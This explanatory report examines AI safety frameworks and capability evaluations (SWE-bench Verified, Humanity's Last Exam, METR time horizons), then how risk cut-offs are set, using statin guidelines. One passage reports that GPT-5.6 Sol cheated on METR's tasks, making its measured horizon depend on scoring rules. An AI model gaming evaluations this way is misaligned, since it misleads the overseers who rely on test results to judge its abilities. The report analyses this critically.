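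Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Reading developers' frameworks the same way would give them a reason to write clearly, though judges are reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that could reasonably mean two things. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI could have amended its framework to include the autonomy condition, published its reasons and released the same model without this dispute.

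### Whether companies will promise less

A developer has a reason to promise less if breaking a promise can lead to a penalty. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and said it could go beyond what regulation required. Two months later, the company dropped that policy's general promise to pause.

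This sequence doesn't show that the law caused the retreat. Anthropic gave other reasons, and if California enforces only the compliance document, the company had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary one. Having two documents may even help, because a company can state an ambitious goal without risking a fine each time it falls short. But its most demanding promises then have the least legal force. They still have some, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, but not by openly abandoning it.

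Penalties are more likely to affect how precisely companies write than how much they promise. Anyone can check whether a company added safeguards after its model solved half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges, but it is much harder to show that the company failed to take "appropriate measures". Lawyers trying to reduce the risk of a penalty will therefore prefer the vaguer wording, which also makes the prediction behind the rule harder to test. Regulators can resist this by requiring specific content, including forecasts that someone can later compare with events.

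### A duty to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to make forecasts. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers, defined largely by what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, they must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

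The prediction and the rule are in the same document but remain separate. A signatory that gives no estimate has broken its commitment. If it gives a careful estimate and the model arrives a year earlier than predicted, it has not necessarily broken any commitment. It can correct the forecast without admitting fault, so it has less reason to defend a bad one.

A company can still make its forecast almost useless by giving a very wide range, such as three months to five years. Probabilities are easier to judge, at least across many forecasts. If companies make ten forecasts that each give an 80% chance of reaching a tier within a year, about eight should come true. Fewer would suggest that companies were predicting too early, but a company can also delay a model after forecasting it. Officials would need to know whether the company had changed its plans, because a prudent delay would otherwise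 look like a forecasting error.

Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A signatory therefore can't rely on an honest forecast for legal protection, which may encourage lawyers to recommend wide ranges.

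## Evaluation standards and their replacement

The EU's Code of Practice makes companies forecast when their models will reach a new tier of ability, but someone still has to test whether a model has reached it. Many of the available tests began as research tools called benchmarks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark combines a problem, a shared dataset with separate examples for training and evaluation, a scoring method, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, for instance, ranks models by how accurately they read handwritten digits. At first, a score is some evidence of what a model can do. The benchmark becomes an evaluation standard once an institution treats the score as settling whether a model is good enough or safe enough.

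### How benchmarks came to judge research

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had the money and authority to make researchers work on the same tasks and be scored the same way, and its approach became the norm in AI. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts, researchers could then rank methods by their results on the same unseen examples. From 2010 to 2017 researchers competed each year to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. In 2012 a deep learning entry had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

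A successful benchmark tends to go through four steps:

1. Scores on the test go together with an ability that people want.
2. Researchers publish their scores side by side, and reviewers, funders and customers start to rely on the ranking.
3. Researchers and companies direct their work at the score.
4. Scores rise faster than the ability, so a high score is weaker evidence of it than before.

By the third step, people have begun to treat the test as a standard that methods ought to meet. If a new method scores badly, reviewers blame the method, although the test may not measure what the method does well.

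The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this change through interviews and computational analysis of AI research. In their account, American funders lost patience with open-ended AI research in the 1980s, and benchmarks gave them a way to measure progress and showed newcomers what counted as a contribution. The drawback was what they call a monoculture, in which nearly everyone pursues accuracy by the same means. Their main evidence, as summarised in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), is that several established approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, declined quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly attribute this to benchmarks, which suited deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. They argue that if publishing in a prestigious venue requires a record score,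 the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly.

The older methods may also have faded because deep learning was better. Showing that benchmarks narrowed research wrongly would require evidence that a neglected method could have done well on something the leaderboards did not measure, such as explaining its answers or using less energy. Benchmarks do seem to have narrowed research, but they had earlier helped deep learning gain acceptance when it was unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and thinks the field might have taken many more years to embrace it without striking results on a test everyone understood.

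Leaderboards can also exaggerate small differences. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that researchers should value ideas above scores, cites studies in which the choice of test set often affected the ranking more than the methods did. Random variation between training runs could be larger than the reported improvement.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that any regularity found in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives his wording. People more often quote a later version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. For benchmarks, it can be put more exactly. Write G for a model's ability, M for its score, and ξ for everything else that affects the score:

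M = G + ξ

Goodhart's law is then the claim that choosing or training models for a high M makes M a worse guide to G. How much worse depends on what ξ contains.

Training a model on the test raises its score without improving its ability to solve new problems. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to 100 of a test's 500 problems. It will score 68%, because it gets those 100 right and 60% of the other 400. This can happen without anyone cheating, since models train on much of the public internet, which may include the answers.

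Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability, even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 versions of a model and publishes the best score. If ability and luck each vary across the versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 7 points above the mean, but the ability of the version that earned it will be only about 3.5 points above the mean.

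A proxy can also fail at extremes. For weak programming models, passing more of a benchmark's automatic checks generally means writing more programs that work. Once a model solves nearly every problem that has correct checks, most of its remaining failures may come from faulty ones. It can then raise its score only by guessing which output a faulty check will accept, which doesn't help customers.

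In the selection example, a higher score still means more ability on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that this holds when errors follow a bell curve, but that the relation can reverse among the top scorers when very large errors are common enough. Suppose 990 models have accurate scores between 30 and 70, and ten models with an ability of 50 have memorised enough answers to score 90. Anyone who picks the highest scorer then gets a mediocre model.

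These causes need different remedies. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent training on the test, and retesting the winner on fresh questions removes the luck in its score. Neither helps at the extremes, where researchers need harder problems or better checks. Sometimes the score rewards a feature that merely accompanies quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because they are more informative. A model rewarded for length will write longer answers without making them more informative.

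### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a test that nobody has targeted may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to. A test of mathematical reasoning has content validity if its problems cover the important kinds of reasoning, and convergent validity if it ranks models similarly to other mathematics tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that scores must correlate more closely between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities. If mathematics scores agree as closely with translation scores as with one another, the tests may be measuring general ability, or simply the size of the model.

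For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of the ability they were supposed to measure, and only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Such tests matter because luck alone can produce sizeable differences in scores. On a test of 500 problems, a model that would solve 80% of such problems in the long run can easily score anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

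The review assessed how well researchers had justified their benchmarks, not how well the benchmarks predict anything. A carelessly justified test might still predict which model a company will find most useful. But if researchers don't state what a test is meant to measure, nobody can say what evidence would show that it had failed, and its users have little to argue about except the score.

### Humanity's Last Exam

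When models' scores on a test bunch together near the top, researchers say the test has saturated, and someone usually writes a harder one. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from chemistry to law, was a standard measure of knowledge until it saturated. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that leading models had all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, close enough for the differences to be noise.

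MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write its replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The team collected specialist questions from contributors around the world for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, and rejected any that leading models could already answer. The best score on the full set was 8% in early 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

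The two figures are not quite comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and the early models did not. The early scores were also low partly because the makers had kept questions that those models got wrong. Understanding AI reports a higher early score, 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but that model couldn't read images and took only the text questions. These differences don't explain away a rise of 66 points, but they make the exact rate of progress uncertain.

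Some of the answers were also wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. If a good share of the answer key is wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score well below 100%, and no one can tell exactly what that score would be. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, so the new version may soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

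The exam's makers could replace it without asking anyone, and companies could keep quoting scores from the old one. Little seems to have depended on which exam companies quoted. People used the scores to compare models and to illustrate how fast AI was improving, but no major safety framework appears to have tied a safeguard to them.

### SWE-bench Verified

Software tests were more closely tied to safety decisions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A fix passes if it satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected good solutions, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links this work to the company's Preparedness Framework, in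 which the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key component of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy. A test that rejected good solutions could make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it was.

Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents the company's evidence. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of limits in the models or flaws in the test. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name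 that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't ask for.

That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so by early 2026 the best models had almost no room left to improve legitimately. The true ceiling could be somewhat different, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3. Such an audit finds tests that are too strict but would miss tests that accept bad solutions.

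Models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible from the instructions alone. To investigate, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of the original human fixes or instructions. Google's model reproduced one fix in detail when given only the problem's ID number.

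OpenAI could not make everyone stop using SWE-bench Verified, but it had influence because of its standing and because it had created this version of the test. It also had a competitive interest in retiring the test, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record of 80.9%. Its evidence of contamination is still persuasive because it published examples that others could check, and one of the contaminated models was its own. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix.

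OpenAI removed the "medium" level from its safety framework in April 2025, before it dropped the benchmark, so no current threshold depended on the benchmark by then. OpenAI did not reopen any earlier risk rating when it dropped the benchmark. If it had, the direction of the benchmark's errors would have mattered. Faulty checks make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous mistake for a safety decision, while contamination makes it look more capable. These errors may partly cancel in the score, but an assessor can't assume that they do.

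### METR's time horizon

Scores on most benchmarks stop at 100%, so METR devised a measure without that limit. It times skilled people on software tasks, then asks how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. That length, in human working time, is the model's 50% time horizon. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

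Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, so it does not describe how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

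In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People soon used METR's chart of this trend for much more than comparing models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR first revised its set of tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose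 from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the improved set of tasks was worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

That is a reasonable trade for a research chart, but it would be more awkward for a rule. If a company had promised safeguards for any model with a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold under the old tasks and above it under the new ones, although the model hadn't changed. METR's own draft framework uses this kind of cut-off for hacking. Readers can also mistake a revised estimate for a change in the models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, said the new estimates confirmed that horizons were now growing tenfold a year, though it acknowledged that METR's choice of tasks might be responsible.

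The larger task set was adequate for only a few months. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. So few tasks were still hard for the model that a handful of results could change the estimate substantially. Later that month, METR (2026) explained that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had affected earlier models less. In May, METR warned on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

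In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on the tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR (2026) acknowledged that the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures makes sense for a customer who wants the job done properly, but someone worried about what the model could do if it tried honestly has less reason to be reassured by the low figure.

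On 20 November METR published a larger revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times were estimates. The models did worse on the judgement tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

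Success on METR's original tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from another index of ability. But OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

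METR publicly declared its own tasks inadequate early on, and it was careful about which decisions its evidence could support. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September, it used five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model quickly. It stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Time-horizon estimates for frontier models, like Anthropic's biology tests, had become too ambiguous to settle a decision by themselves. Forecasters who had extrapolated the earlier trend had no comparable procedure for withdrawing their conclusions.

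### Keeping a flawed standard

Replacing a test interrupts the record of scores, and the gap may be permanent if the old models are no longer available to run on the new test. A flawed test can still measure a trend accurately if its error stays the same. If all of METR's human completion times were double the true values, horizons of two and four hours would really be one and two hours, and the horizon would still have doubled.

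There is some evidence that METR's trend has this kind of stability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

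Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doesn't necessarily rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that multiplying the human completion time by a given factor always makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. People who keep using the old series should take these differences into account.

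The case for keeping SWE-bench Verified is weaker, because its errors probably grow over time. Newer models have had more chances to see the answers, so contamination could raise scores even if ability stayed the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page keeps the benchmark available but labels it "Flawed", which seems right for a historical record. Someone comparing two models from 2024 may still learn something from it, but a safety team deciding on a release in late 2026 should use something else.

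A fixed test also protects against a company replacing a test because it dislikes the result, since it can always find some flaw to justify the change. This is a good reason to require that both the old and new tests be run on the same models before the new one takes over, as METR did in January. The overlap shows how much of an apparent change in ability comes from the change of test. But a safety team can't wait for a long overlap if the old test has already stopped detecting dangerous models.

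Replacing an evaluation can make trends harder to establish, as METR's new judgement tasks show. The tasks measure more directly what people want to know about automated research, but there are few of them and almost no past results to compare against. Models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

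## Separating the estimate from the cut-off

METR's revision of its tasks would have put GPT-5 above a three-hour cut-off, although the model hadn't changed. Whether a company should then have added safeguards depends on how it chose three hours. The estimate and the cut-off are especially easy to confuse among the five pieces of a model-based rule, because people state them in the same units. Evidence can correct an estimate, but a cut-off also depends on how bad it is to act needlessly and to fail to act when needed.

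### Deriving a cut-off

Suppose a model gives the probability, p, that some case needs action. Acting on a case that didn't need it costs H, and acting on one that did gains B compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × H, so acting is better when

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(H + B)

If H is 1 and B is 9, the cut-off is 1/10, or 10%. At a probability of 20%, acting has an expected benefit of 1.8 and an expected harm of 0.8. At 5%, the expected benefit is 0.45 and the expected harm is 0.95.

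*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, and notes that the weights are usually subjective and differ between clinicians and between patients. Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient's risk is 8% but disagree about treatment, without either being wrong about the patient.

The formula also works backwards, from a cut-off to the relative harm of the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 80/20 is 4. By the same calculation, an institution that acts at 10% is implicitly treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless action.

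### Correcting a model under a fixed cut-off

All this assumes the model's probabilities are right. Suppose it estimates everyone's risk at twice the true value. An institution with a 10% cut-off then treats people whose true risk is 5%, as if a missed case were 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. If statisticians correct the model but leave the cut-off at 10%, everyone with a true risk between 5% and 10% loses treatment, which is a large change in policy that no one decided to make.

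The change may still be an improvement. If the institution chose 10% by weighing harms and benefits at 1 to 9, it had been overtreating people by mistake, and the correction gives it the policy it wanted. But if it chose 10% because doctors saw that patients above that line did well on treatment, it should lower the cut-off to 5% when it corrects the model, since a 10% estimate from the old model meant a true risk of 5%. Institutions need to record how they chose a cut-off, because the reason can't be worked out from the number alone.

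The effect can be large. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the risk of heart disease and stroke. With the traditional 20% cut-off, one selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated risk. The overestimating model was very slightly better at ranking patients from low risk to high. Someone who compared only the rankings would have chosen it and nearly doubled the number of men selected.

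### Statins and the 7.5% line

In 2013, American guidelines began using the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They recommended statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for many adults whose estimated risk was 7.5% or above. The equations were based on data from about 25,000 people, some of them born before 1930. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, based on data from more than 3 million recent patients. PREVENT generally gives a risk 40% to 50% lower than the Pooled Cohort Equations do for the same person.

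Several teams calculated what would happen if doctors switched equations and kept the 7.5% cut-off. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, cite two earlier estimates that 14 to 17 million fewer adults would qualify for statins. Their own figure is 10.4 million, perhaps partly because they also applied PREVENT to people in their late seventies, whom the old rule left out. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that among 36,430 patients in one group of clinics who were not yet taking statins, the number eligible fell by 78%.

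The guideline's authors did not keep 7.5%. Blumenthal (2026), in *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, sets out new risk groups for use with PREVENT:

| Risk group | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussion |
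| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

One of the panel's three reasons for these figures came from trials. A moderate dose of a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 35%, and causes about one extra case of diabetes for every 100 people who take it for ten years. If the two outcomes count equally, treating someone who would have stayed well does an expected harm of 0.01, and treating someone who would have had a heart attack or stroke has an expected net benefit of 0.35 − 0.01, or 0.34. The cut-off is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.34), or 2.9%, which the panel rounded to 3%. For high doses, which cut risk by 45% but cause one extra case of diabetes for every 33 people, the same calculation gives about 7%.

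Counting the two outcomes equally is a value judgement, and Blumenthal acknowledges that they are not equally severe. If a heart attack or stroke is three times as bad as a diagnosis of diabetes, the cut-off for moderate doses drops to about 1%. The panel would have to choose a weight even if it had better equations.

The trial calculation also gave 3% in 2013. But the panel suspected the old equations overestimated risk, so it told doctors to begin considering statins at 5%. That was sensible, but it put a correction for the model's error into the cut-off. The correction had to be removed once a more accurate model was available, and a doctor who saw only "5%" could not have known it was there.

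The panel's other two reasons were about continuity. It matched each old risk group to a PREVENT range that covers roughly the same people, and it compared how many people fell above the old and new cut-offs. Of 70 million adults whose treatment depended on their estimated risk, the old equations put 26 million at 5% or above, and PREVENT put 25 million at 3% or above.

The match is looser at the guideline's cut-off for recommending a statin. Lowering the old cut-off of 7.5% by 40% to 50% gives 3.75% to 4.5%, so the new cut-off of 5% is somewhat stricter. Diao and colleagues found that lowering the cut-off to 5% restored the recommendation for 7.4 million of the 10.4 million people, leaving 3.0 million fewer with one than before. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* found that 506 people in a long-running study of heart disease lost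 their recommendation under the new cut-off, and that 4.9% of them had gone on to have a heart attack or stroke, a rate close to the 5% cut-off.

The guideline also made statins a reasonable option for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%, a change that correcting the estimate did not require. With these and other optional cases included, Diao and colleagues put the increase in eligibility at 20.8 million adults. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 11.2 million, and the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million. The samples represent populations of very different sizes, and as shares of those populations the increases are similar,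 at about 12%, 14% and 11% respectively.

The new guideline adds 20 million people because of a decision to count harm over 30 years as well as ten. The new equations, PREVENT, estimate lower risk than the old ones, though an official who heard only the total might think they had raised the estimates. People can support or oppose the decision whatever they think of PREVENT.

### Whose risk the model estimates

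The formula requires the risk a person would face without treatment. Many people in modern medical records take statins, which lowers the heart attack rate in the data used to build a model. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* reports that PREVENT underestimated the risk of patients who were not taking statins. The old equations were more accurate for these patients, except those at highest risk.

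This weakens the guideline's argument for 3%, which relies on PREVENT being accurate. If untreated people shown a 3% risk really face 4%, doctors following the guideline will start considering statins later than the trial calculation supports. Here too, using a model changes the evidence for it. As more people take statins because of a risk estimate, the risks in the next set of records will be lower, and the next model will put fewer people above a fixed cut-off.

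An institution also cannot fix a poor model with one conversion factor. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of many studies, found that the older equations' overestimates varied between settings and populations. They were larger for people at high risk, many of whom would have qualified for treatment anyway. A new cut-off can restore the total number of people treated, but some people will gain treatment and others will lose it. Diao and colleagues estimate that, under the new 5% cut-off, 3.5 million fewer men and 0.6 million more women qualify.

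### Values inside the estimate

Some philosophers deny that an estimate can be free of value judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in going beyond the evidence.

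Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. The same finding may guide many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. A safety assessor follows Jeffrey's advice by reporting a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, instead of "no crossing". Readers can then apply their own cut-off, whether 5% or 60%.

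Rudner had anticipated this answer. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists make risky choices well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists in different years examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Dioxin looks more dangerous if the doubtful slides are counted as tumours, so a probability calculated from the slides depends on that choice even if nobody mentions it.

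PREVENT's developers made a choice of this kind when they left out race, which the old equations had used. Blumenthal says that race did not improve the predictions, and Diao and colleagues also describe its removal as addressing a concern about fairness. They estimate that with the 5% cut-off, the share of Black adults with a recommendation falls by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for all adults, and warn that existing gaps in treatment may widen. Judging this choice requires considering both accuracy and the effects on patients.

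Institutions still have reason to keep estimates and cut-offs apart as far as they can, even though Douglas is right that Jeffrey's division of labour can't be complete. When values affect an estimate through an identifiable choice, modellers can run the calculation both ways and publish the difference, so that readers can see how much depends on that choice. The researchers who applied the new cut-off to the long-running heart study did this. The share of participants with a recommendation fell by 4.8 percentage points with PREVENT's fullest version, which uses extra measurements, and by 1.2 points with the basic version.

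Putting deliberate caution into the cut-off instead of the estimate also lets everyone see how much there is. If three teams each supply one factor in a risk calculation, and each doubles its figure to be safe, the result is eight times too high. Managers who then add a safety margin to the cut-off are being cautious a fourth time, probably without knowing about the other three.

### What makes a model a good guide

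A model that predicts well may still be a bad guide to action. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, ask how a model can give people good reasons to act. They exclude cases in which a model only supplies facts. An accurate map, for example, helps a traveller reach a chosen destination, but it isn't a recommendation to go there. PREVENT likewise supplies only an estimate, and it becomes part of a normative model, one that issues recommendations, only when a panel adds a cut-off.

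Models often contain assumptions that their makers know are false, which makes such a model hard to treat as an argument. If someone argues that you ought to exercise because you ought to live healthily and can't do so without exercise, the argument gives you no reason to exercise if the second premise is false. Beck and Jahn's main example of a model with false assumptions is expected utility theory, which recommends the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. It assumes that people can compare any two outcomes and that their preferences are infinitely fine-grained. The cut-off formula similarly assumes that one number can express how a patient weighs diabetes against a stroke.

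Beck and Jahn tentatively prefer another explanation. People already have well-founded judgements about some cases. A good normative model captures the pattern in these judgements with a few assumptions, and extends it to cases where people are unsure. It can do this even if some of the assumptions are false, but only if people start with enough sound judgements that have support from outside the model. Even then, Beck and Jahn think the guidance is fairly weak.

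The statin panel's stronger reason is that the cut-off extends the trial results. The trials support treatment for some patients independently of any risk equation, so they are a sound starting point. Matching the new groups to the old ones is a weaker reason, because doctors had used the old equations to decide who belonged in the old groups. Continuity has some value, since it spares millions of people a sudden change in advice, but if the earlier recommendations were wrong, a new cut-off that reproduces them will be wrong too.

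### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly set cut-offs on what a model can do, not on how much harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting with a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given amount of damage. Under one such threshold, for example, releasing a model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. The company or a regulator would choose this limit, trace the ways a model could lead to such an attack, and estimate the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way to decide what safety measures power plants need.

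Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a billion-dollar attack, and a more capable model gives each attempt a slightly better chance of success:

| Hacking challenges the model can solve | Added chance per attempt | Added yearly risk, 20 attempts | Added yearly risk, 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Eight-hour | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
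| Sixteen-hour | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

With a limit of 0.1% and 20 attempts a year, the company needs extra safeguards somewhere between the eight-hour and sixteen-hour levels. If investigators then discover that 60 groups are trying, eight-hour models exceed the limit and the company has to lower the capability threshold. Its estimate of the risk has risen, but its tolerance for risk is the same. If it instead raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.5%, sixteen-hour models become acceptable with 20 attempts, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If the company set only a capability threshold, both changes would appear as a new number of hours. This scheme would require it to say whether it had changed the estimate or the limit.

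Limits in other industries show how much choice there is in setting one. Koessler and colleagues report that the limits for an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A limit also has to specify what it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as falling debris. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall.

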